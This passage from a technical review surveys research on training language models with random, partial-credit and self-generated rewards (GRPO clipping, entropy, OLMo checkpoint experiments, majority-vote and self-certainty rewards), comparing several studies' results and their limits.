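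The training runs are stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues used the same training problems, learning rate, group size and clipping limit as Shao's team, and generally did six independent runs per setting. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also tightened the limit from 0.2 to 0.15 and 0.1. Some of these runs failed to improve, but the successful ones all ended at roughly 70% on MATH-500.

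If clipping bias produced the gain, more clipping should probably have made the gain faster or more reliable. The successful runs all reached 70%, and the untrained model scores about the same with a better prompt. Those runs may therefore have brought out an ability the model already had, whatever caused the change.

### Entropy falls with clipping and rises without it

Chen and colleagues do think that clipping has a consistent effect, but on the policy's entropy rather than its accuracy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

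$$\mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

For two actions, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when each has a probability of 0.5. It is 0.61 for a split of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. A model with low entropy tends to give similar answers each time.

In the experiments with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. A standard approximation predicts neither change. Under that approximation, entropy falls when likely answers get high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do, but random advantages are unrelated to likelihood.

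The approximation fails because it leaves out clipping and all effects that depend on the square of the step size. For a policy with two actions, Chen and colleagues calculate that one random update without clipping lowers entropy on average if the more likely action has a probability below about 0.82, and raises it if the policy is more lopsided. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 training questions and found that Qwen's policy was lopsided enough for entropy to rise on 358 of the questions, which fits the observed increase. Clipping lowers entropy, and they show that in practice this effect is large enough to reverse the trend.

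This agrees with Shao's measurements, in which clipping raised the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. A policy that gives more probability to its likely tokens generally has lower entropy. Chen and colleagues and Shao's team describe much the same change, which the former call regularisation and the latter call a bias towards the model's prior behaviour.

Lower entropy cannot explain the improvement by itself. If a model gives the right answer 70% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time, training that sharpens the split to 90% and 10% raises its accuracy. If the wrong answer starts at 70% instead, the same sharpening lowers accuracy from 30% to 10%, with the same drop in entropy.

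Chen and colleagues observed both patterns. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder for it than the DeepScaleR collection. With clipping, entropy collapsed while accuracy fluctuated, and one run ended with a worse policy. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others declined. On the easier DeepScaleR problems, accuracy often rose along with entropy when clipping was off. They conclude that entropy and performance have no direct causal relationship. The evidence supports the slightly narrower claim that the effect of lower entropy depends on whether the model's most probable answers are right.

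### Gains in other models

Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its reasoning model R1, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. This suggests that clipping does more than strengthen Qwen's habit of writing code, since that alone should not help models without the habit.

Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its updates became enormous and its score collapsed. With clipping, it also improved and remained stable. Clipping is meant to prevent such collapses, and researchers rarely leave it out. Both models also made steady early gains when trained on AIME problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made little progress.

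These results don't contradict Shao's finding that random rewards failed to help ordinary Llama models, which Chen and colleagues accept, but they do show that the effect is not specific to Qwen2.5-Math. They are less convincing as evidence against contamination. QwQ comes from the same Alibaba team as Qwen, so it is not a fully independent family. Chen and colleagues also describe Llama and QwQ as uncontaminated in one place but say elsewhere that the distilled Llama's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500.

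A model could also score higher by learning to finish sooner, without reasoning any better. Reasoning models write long answers, and the distilled Llama's runs allowed at most 8,192 tokens.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) provides separate evidence that spurious rewards can help without the use of code. They helped a Llama model on only two of the study's tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, and the model almost never used code on either task before or after training. Training could still have strengthened some other habit.

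### A model of misplaced rewards

Chen and colleagues propose that whether random rewards help a model depends on how strong the model is on the training problems. They use a reward-misalignment model to calculate how much credit correct answers lose when a coin flip, instead of an accurate checker, decides the reward.

Take a group of four answers, three correct and one wrong. A checker gives the correct answers 1 and the wrong one 0, so the average is 0.75. Each correct answer is 0.25 above average, and together they receive a net push of +0.75. (The model leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) With a coin, the net push on the three correct answers depends on which answers happen to win:

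| Correct answers rewarded | Chance | Net push if the wrong answer gets 0 | Net push if the wrong answer gets 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0 | −0.75 |
| One | 3/8 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Two | 3/8 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Three | 1/8 | +0.75 | 0 |

The "damage" is the shortfall from the checker's +0.75. If the coin rewards two correct answers and not the wrong one, the damage is 0.25. If it rewards the wrong answer and only one correct one, the damage is 1.25. In a group of *G* answers with $n_c$ correct, the damage Δ has

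$$\mathbb E[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when eight are correct, 3 when twelve are correct, and about 0.9 when fifteen are correct. Its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.87 and then to 0.48. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why models that start near 50% accuracy fluctuate widely while those near 70% improve more smoothly. They also prove that rewarded mistakes account for a smaller share of the damage as correct answers become the majority, and infer from this that stronger models are more likely to benefit.

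The calculation explains the fluctuations reasonably well but not the improvement, because nothing in it makes correct answers more likely over time. The eight possible pushes in the table, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero. This is true for any number of correct answers, because the average damage always equals the whole push that a correct checker would have given. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain from a correct checker.

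The formulas are also symmetric, so a group with four correct answers out of sixteen has the same average damage and variance as a group with twelve. By these measures, a very weak model should be as stable as a strong one. The calculation also uses only the number of correct answers, so it cannot explain why two versions of a model changed by different amounts in a later test that trained them on identical answers and identical random rewards.

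### Where the studies conflict

All three research groups agree that random rewards have an expected gradient of zero without clipping. Their results on how clipping changes a policy are also compatible. Clipping raised token probabilities in Shao's runs and lowered entropy in Chen's, and GRPO drifted towards the more likely arm in Oertell's bandit experiment. The groups disagree about whether the effect of clipping explains why the maths scores rose.

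| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| GRPO with clipping | Rose by about 21 points | Rose or fell, depending on the seed | Some runs rose, others did not |
| Without clipping | No reliable gain, though some runs rose | Flat (RLOO and REBEL) | Often rose |

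Differences between random seeds could explain much of the disagreement about clipping. Suppose half of all runs improve, with or without clipping. In a set of six runs, at least five would improve 11% of the time, and at most one would improve another 11% of the time. One group could easily conclude that clipping helps and another that it hurts. Chance is a less plausible explanation for Shao's clipped runs, since all four non-zero reward probabilities led to gains of 15 to 20 points. If each run had an even chance of improving, all four would improve only one time in sixteen.

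However, an even chance may be the wrong assumption. The zero-gradient result is about the average change in the weights, and a test score may not change linearly with the weights. If the two-action policy gives A a probability of 0.2, raising θ by 1 increases that probability to 0.40, and lowering θ by 1 reduces it to 0.08. The average is 0.24, although the average change in θ is zero. Similarly, a model that starts with an unsuitable prompt may have more room to improve than to get worse, so random changes to its weights could raise its average score even if the updates are unbiased. This would explain why Chen's runs often improved without clipping, which the clipping bias and the reward-misalignment model don't explain.

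It would not explain why RLOO and REBEL stayed flat. Oertell's team used a learning rate one fifth as large and, according to Chen and colleagues, cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, a quarter of what the model can handle. Smaller steps would produce less random movement that could become a gain. But PPO and GRPO changed the model considerably in the same study, so small steps are probably not the only reason.

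The prompt is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues say that Shao's prompt omitted the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which theirs included. But Shao and colleagues describe using Qwen's official system prompt, which contains that instruction. The two teams also used different training software, and if the programs divide a batch into updates differently, that would change how often clipping occurs.

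Differences between models explain less of the disagreement, since all three groups ran their main tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They disagree about whether that model improves more reliably with clipping than without it. Settling this would take many more than six runs of each kind, all with the same prompt, number of updates and amount of data per update. Shao's one-update runs changed the number of updates along with the clipping, and Oertell's comparison changed the whole algorithm. Chen's comparison comes closest to this test, and it supports the view that random rewards can improve this model without clipping.

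## What the starting model and the prompts contribute

Random rewards often improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did not help ordinary Llama models trained with the same algorithm, so the algorithm alone can't explain the gains. Later experiments kept the rewards random and varied the starting model or the prompts. The starting model and the prompts both affect how much a model changes, but runs with identical settings differ so widely that it is much harder to say what makes a model improve.

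### One set of answers, two learners

Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because each model normally trains on its own answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao and colleagues removed this difference. They used two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2-7B. The first was saved at the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The second was saved 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, a stage that uses a more selective mix of texts, including school mathematics problems.

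Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems that a program had generated from templates. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, using the same coin flips as rewards. They did this 16 times, with new answers and coin flips each time, and tested the models on 200 other problems.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
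|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The reward-misalignment model can't explain this difference between the learners, and neither can clipping, which the researchers left out of this experiment.

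The difference was less consistent than it appears from the averages. With answers from the pre-training checkpoint, the mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint in only 6 of 16 pairs, and less in 9. Nearly all of the mid-training checkpoint's average gain came from a single run that reached 80%. The other 15 runs ended at 13.9% on average, about where they had started. Only one of the six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, which used these same answers, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more than the other checkpoint's, whether up or down.

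The measured effect of training also depends on the scoring method. If the scoring program found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the text. Some models solve a problem and then invent another one, so the program could take a number from the wrong problem. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of an invented question, the pre-training checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's was 14.5%. With this scoring, training lowered the pre-training checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2% and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to 38.4% or 39.3%, depending on who had written the answers.

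The researchers had not validated this second scoring method, but its results strengthen the case that the learner matters, since training on the same answers and rewards improved one model and made the other worse. They also make the gains less impressive, because the model that improved started out worse at arithmetic and, on average, still did not reach the other model's starting level.

### What the prompts bring out

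Mao and colleagues next kept the starting model fixed and changed the prompts. They took the last checkpoint from mid-training, which solved 20.5% of the test problems, and trained it with random rewards on five kinds of prompt. Four began with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The fifth was all random tokens. The test always used real problems.

| Training prompts | Runs | Average final score | Best | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
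|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real maths problem | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and maths problem with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and exam question from another subject | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Large gains occurred only when the prompt included the maths instruction, even if no readable question followed it. But keeping the instruction with random tokens lowered the average score, and the difference between four large gains with the instruction and none without it could easily be chance (p = 0.125). Scores clearly moved further with the instruction, changing by more than ten points up or down in 16 of 32 runs, compared with none without it. The researchers had also removed digits and words such as "solve" from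 the prompts without the instruction, so they can't attribute the whole effect to the instruction itself.

The same comparison on two other models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from about 44% to 51% with the instruction, and four of its eight runs gained more than ten points. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%, although one run reached 64%.

The mathematics of random rewards helps explain why prompts matter. For any prompt *x*, the average policy gradient is zero, but the gradients scatter around zero by an amount that depends on the prompt:

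$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g\mid x)=\frac{a_G}{G}\,F(x)$$

Here $\hat g$ is the gradient from one group of *G* answers, $a_G$ is the average squared advantage, and $F(x)$ measures how sensitive the model's answer probabilities for *x* are to each parameter. A maths instruction makes the model write maths, so the random updates change parameters that affect how it writes maths. Prompts that bring out other text change the model in other directions.

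Random steps can also change the average score, even if they favour no direction. For one parameter θ and a smooth score *f*, the average change is approximately $\tfrac12 f''(\theta)s^2$, where $s^2$ is the average squared step and $f''$ measures how the score curves. This curvature is why random steps raised the two-action policy's average chance of choosing A when that chance started at 0.2. They would have lowered it by the same amount if it had started at 0.8. Whether random steps help therefore depends partly on where the model starts.

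### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, using either a narrow set of 100 maths problems from DeepScaleR or a broad set of 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. With the maths problems, the model improved on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and AMC, as in Shao's experiments. With the conversations, it improved very little on MATH and got worse on AMC. The model's entropy stayed low when it trained on the maths problems, but jumped at the first step and remained high when it trained on the conversations.

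They then trained versions of OLMo 3, a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI. The broad set contained 10,000 prompts on maths, coding and following instructions. Entropy rose in all three versions, but later in those that had more prior fine-tuning. In a version fine-tuned on example answers, entropy rose sharply around step 400, and scores on tests of maths, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed at the same time.

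When the researchers trained this version on only 100 maths prompts, its entropy fell slightly and the damage was mostly to its maths. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, dropped from 86% to about 32% by step 400. Its general-knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%, and its instruction-following score from about 79% to 77%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set makes a model more certain of the answers it already tends to give, which helps if those answers are mostly right. The entropy measurements support the claim about certainty, but the OLMo result is hard to reconcile with the claim about when this helps. A model that gets 86% of GSM8K right should gain, or at least lose little, if training only strengthens its usual answers. The training problems may have been harder for the model than the test problems, or the random updates may have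 damaged something that entropy does not measure.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of breadth. The narrow sets covered different subjects from the broad ones and were smaller, so the model saw each narrow prompt far more often. Testing a set of 10,000 maths problems or 100 varied conversations would help separate these effects. The results do show that random rewards can improve, damage or barely affect mathematical performance depending on the prompts, even though the rewards are equally uninformative in every case.

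### Why random rewards carry no information about correctness

Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards can't give a model information about which answers are correct. Suppose someone trains a model twice from the same starting point, with the same random numbers deciding the prompts, the sampled words and the rewards, but with a different answer key the second time. Since training never uses the key, both runs produce the same first answers, rewards and update. The next step then starts from identical models, and so does every step after it. The final models are therefore identical, so neither can have learned anything from its key.

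This doesn't prevent the model from improving, because a maths question already determines its answer. The model may lack a reliable way to work the answer out, and changes to its weights can make that easier without any feedback on correctness. The theorem rules out the reward as a source of correct answers, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model.

The proof also covers only what happens during a run. Mao and colleagues chose the learning rate and another training setting after scoring 1,224 exploratory runs with the answer key. The key therefore influenced the procedure, though it did not affect any reward in the later runs.

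Picking the best run by its test score reintroduces the answer key more directly. One checkpoint from mid-training scored 21.0% before training with random rewards. Its eight runs ended between 0% and 82.0%, with an average of 22.5%. The average gain was 1.5 points, but someone who kept only the best run would report a gain of 61 points. Random rewards produced that model, but identifying it required the correct answers.

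Choosing one of *N* runs adds little information, at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or three bits for eight runs. But a single bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one, so this limit doesn't cap how much the score can rise. Stopping a run when its test score is highest has a similar effect. One run on the exam questions reached 86.0% at step 300 but ended at 22.5%.

### Three stages of training response

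Mao and colleagues propose using random-reward training to measure what they call reachability:

$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A}\ \mathbb E\left[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0))\right]$$

This is the highest average score *J* that an allowed training procedure $\mathcal A$ can reach from the starting weights $\theta_0$ within a budget *B*. Because *J* is averaged over runs, the score of the best single run is not an estimate of it. The average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on the largest gain achievable without correctness feedback.

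They trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on the arithmetic problems, with four runs per checkpoint for correct rewards and eight for random ones, and describe three stages:

| Stage | Example checkpoint | Starting score | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens into pre-training | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Receptive | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
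| Autodidactic, or self-taught | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

Models with the same score before reinforcement learning can improve by different amounts. Two early checkpoints, taken 462 and 839 billion tokens into pre-training, both scored 3.5%. After training with correct rewards, the earlier one averaged 5.3% and the later one 31.1%.

The evidence for the third stage is much weaker than the table suggests. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, exceeding ten points at only three checkpoints and falling below zero at four. The average gain across all 96 runs was about 3.7 points, slightly less than at the end of pre-training, when the model supposedly could not yet teach itself. Correct rewards were far more dependable, with 45 of 48 mid-training runs ending above 90%.

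Mid-training changed the range of outcomes. None of the 200 random-reward runs that started from pre-training checkpoints ended at 50% or more, compared with 15 of the 96 that started from mid-training checkpoints. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% at some point but finished below it. This change is better described as the model becoming more sensitive to random updates than as it learning to teach itself.

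The researchers had told the model to put its final answer on a separate line in a fixed format. When they counted only answers that followed this instruction, even the 15 successful runs all scored below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero. The models often gave the right number but had stopped using the requested format.

Random rewards can also undo what correct rewards have taught. In a smaller experiment, five runs received correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. Two reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 1.0% and 3.0%. The other three ended between 54.0% and 90.5%.

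OLMo-3-7B followed a similar sequence, although large gains from random rewards appeared only late in mid-training. A smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, did not reach the third stage at any of the four checkpoints tested.

### When the reward has to be informative

Starting from the end of OLMo-2's pre-training, training with correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. The model could learn the task, but only if the rewards distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even a correct reward can fail if the model almost never does what the reward is meant to encourage. Clay and colleagues set out to test other researchers' coverage principle, the idea that pre-training prepares a model for reinforcement learning mainly by giving good answers a reasonable chance of appearing.

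To control that chance, they taught models to produce a 14-word film quotation. They first fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to make it almost impossible, and left a third unchanged. They then trained with a sparse reward, which the model receives only when it produces the whole quotation. Each cell in the table gives the probability of producing the quotation before and after this training.

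| Model | Quotation made likely | Unchanged | Quotation suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The chance that a group of answers contains a success explains most of this pattern. If a model produces the quotation 3.5% of the time, about a quarter of groups of eight answers contain at least one success, compared with only about 4% of groups if it produces the quotation 0.5% of the time. When every answer in a group earns nothing, the algorithm can't use the reward to favor one over another. The unchanged Qwen2-7B needed about 40 steps before its rewards started to climb. The unchanged Qwen3-1.7B improved twentyfold, so it might have kept improving with longer training.

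A dense reward gives credit for partial progress. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues based it on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's text into the target. If *D* is this distance and *n* is the length of the longer text, the reward is 1 − *D*/*n*. If the target is "cart", the text "cat" needs one insertion, so it earns 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. With this reward, the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quotation 48.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward.

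The researchers repeated the test with a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The solutions lie on two lines, which contain 51 and 67 of these pairs and share (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. For the dense reward, a second language model checked five steps of the solution and gave more credit for later steps. The correct final answer earned 1, and an answer of 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6.

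Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with the sparse reward raised this to 10.2%, and training with the dense reward raised it to 92.2%. A copy first fine-tuned on the correct answer reached 86 to 87% with either reward. The dense reward's partial credit was therefore most useful when complete solutions were rare.

This is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers a model already gives fairly often. But the reward contained a lot of information about this one problem, and the researchers tested the model on the same problem they had trained it on. Dense rewards also did not always work. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, and still never produced it after training with partial credit. The copy of Qwen2.5 trained to avoid 117 never gave the right answer either, although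 its average reward rose to about 0.6. Completing all five steps earns that reward, but so does the near miss 118, so the model may have learned to answer 118.

Even informative rewards may mostly help a model choose among methods it already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One copy learned from examples that always worked forwards through the operations, another from examples that worked backwards, and a third from a random mixture.

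All three copies of the model solved about 80% of short problems before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained them on longer problems with a reward for correct final answers. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, but the mixed copy reached at least 95% in all three runs. It had learned to work forwards on one kind of problem and backwards on the other. The researchers saw no new methods emerge.

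A model could not reliably learn this choice from a random reward, which would reward the suitable and unsuitable methods equally often. A correct reward was not sufficient either, because the copies that had seen only one method never found the other. The reward depended only on the final answer, so these runs don't show whether partial credit could have led a model to discover the missing method.

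### Does the pattern hold across tasks?

*Mirage or Method?* compares correct and random rewards on a wider range of tasks. It proposes that unreliable rewards help only when a model is already well suited to a task, a condition it calls model-task alignment. It measures this alignment by pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt has an 81% chance of being right at least once in 16, so a low score on single attempts can hide considerable ability.

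The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems and on logic puzzles. The table shows some of the results. Operation and Counterfactual are parts of a reasoning test designed to depend little on stored knowledge. SynLogic contains generated puzzles, and BBH is a varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Alignment | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
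|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2% | 79.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen, BBH | Weak | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama, Counterfactual | Strong | 86.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% |
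| Llama, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0% |

Random rewards helped in every combination where alignment was classed as strong, although Llama gained less than one point on Counterfactual. They usually failed or did harm where alignment was weak, but Qwen gained on SynLogic. Neither model could complete any Operation question word for word when given the first part, so memorisation of those questions is unlikely to explain the gains there. Correct rewards did better than random ones in all nine cases, often by a wide margin.

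The pattern is suggestive, but each cell contains a single score. In Mao's experiments, runs with identical settings ended as much as 91.5 points apart, so one result from random rewards is weak evidence of the average. OLMo-2 may also be a counterexample. Its pre-training checkpoint already solved 41.5% of the arithmetic problems under the alternative scoring, yet training on random rewards made it worse.

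*Mirage or Method?* also tests which part of a correct reward a model needs. In some runs, the model learned only from wrong answers, by making them less likely, and in others only from correct answers. On MATH-500, Qwen reached 68.7% from wrong answers alone and 70.3% from correct ones, almost as high as the 71.0% it reached with both. On SynLogic, where it started at 1.5%, wrong answers alone brought no improvement, while correct answers alone raised its score to 24.8%. Making mistakes less likely leaves mostly good answers when a model is often right, but mainly other mistakes when it is nearly always wrong. In that case, the few correct answers contain most of what it needs to learn.

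## Rewards computed from a model's own answers

Some newer methods score an answer by how well it agrees with the model's other answers, or by how confident the model was while writing it. Unlike random rewards, these scores carry information about which answers are correct, but only because a model's own behaviour is a clue to whether it is right. For up to a few hundred updates, models trained this way have kept pace with models trained on correct answers. In several experiments they then collapsed and gave the same answer to every question.

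Methods that compute rewards from a model's own answers, like training with random rewards, never use an answer key, so any improvement has to come from what the model can already work out at least some of the time.

### Voting on the answer

If a model answers the same question many times, its most common answer is usually more accurate than a single attempt, because correct attempts agree while mistakes tend to scatter. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this into a reward. Their method, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, trains a model on the questions of a test without the answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and a program takes the most common final answer, $\hat y$, as the label. An answer with the final result $y_i$ then earns

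$$r(y_i)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }y_i=\hat y\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GRPO updates the model on 32 of its 64 answers. Researchers call the method for choosing the label a majority vote, but the winning answer can have far less than half the votes. The program takes a new vote whenever a question comes up again, so the labels change as the model does.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its MATH-500 score rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The MATH-500 gain was close to the one Zuo and colleagues got by training the model on the test's real answers.

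### Ten answers, right and wrong

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets 12 six times, 10 twice, and 8 and 15 once each. The vote picks 12. The table compares GRPO's advantages under the vote with those under a correct checker.

| Final answer | Times given | Vote | Checker, if 12 is correct | Checker, if 10 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | +0.82 | +0.82 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | −1.22 | −1.22 | +2.00 |
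| 8 | 1 | −1.22 | −1.22 | −0.50 |
| 15 | 1 | −1.22 | −1.22 | −0.50 |

If 12 is correct, the vote assigns the same rewards as the checker would, but if 10 is correct, the vote makes the right answer less likely and the most common mistake more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

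The test score can rise while this happens. Suppose a test has 70 questions that the model answers correctly 60% of the time and 30 that it answers correctly 20% of the time, and on each of those 30 its most common answer is wrong. Its score is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, the score rises to 70%, but the model now gets the 30 questions wrong on every attempt. If training has no other effect, the final score equals the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was correct before training.

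The AIME result roughly fits this account, since the first votes were right on 37% of the questions and the trained model scored 40.2%. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared votes of 32 answers before and after similar training on test questions, and found only limited gains in the votes' accuracy. But in one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, on the AMC competition, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original votes. They attribute this to the labels changing during training, since the model's votes improve as the model does.

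Some of the gain may simply come from the model learning to finish its answers, which the vote rewards as any label would. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was probably holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens.

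Zuo and colleagues offer another reason poor labels can work, which they call a "lucky hit". When a label is wrong, most of the answers that don't match it are wrong too, so they correctly earn zero. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right but 92% of the rewards were. High reward accuracy can be uninformative, though, because if a model is right once in ten attempts, a program that gave every answer zero would be 90% accurate and would teach the model nothing. In the example where 10 is correct, the vote treats it the same as the wrong answers 8 and 15. Scattered mistakes do help in one way, because later votes can more easily overturn a wrong answer with a small lead.

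### Rewarding confidence

Voting works only if a program can compare final answers, which is hard with computer code or an essay. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded the model's confidence instead. Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance of these probabilities from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely:

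$$u(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\ln\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big)$$

Here $|o|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token *j* at position *i*. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split of probability scores 0, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.51, and a split of 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.61. GRPO then makes the more confident answers more likely.

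Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with three rewards. They tested it on maths (GSM8K and MATH-500), writing code (LiveCodeBench) and predicting code output (CRUXEval-O).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
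| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, models trained with a correct checker did barely better than models trained on the vote, and only a few points better than models trained on self-certainty. Random rewards in the same set-up badly damaged the model, so the gains did not come merely from updating it.

The advantage in writing code is less reliable, because it depended on GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. Without the penalty, the model trained on self-certainty scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, below its score before training. With Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, self-certainty and correct rewards led to LiveCodeBench scores within a point of each other.

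Entropy minimisation rewards confidence in another form. Agarwal and colleagues proposed it as a reward in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits as the first study of the idea in language-model post-training. The reward is the negative of the total entropy of the model's token probabilities:

$$r(o)=-\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathcal H(p_i)$$

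Here $\mathcal H(p_i)$ is the entropy at position *i*. It is already 0.06 for the split of 0.99 and 0.01 and cannot fall below zero, so this reward levels off as the model becomes certain, while self-certainty keeps growing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument for rewarding low entropy, which is that pre-trained models already have most of the knowledge they need and make errors mainly because they are uncertain when choosing tokens. Other researchers reward higher entropy, because a model that becomes certain too early stops exploring.

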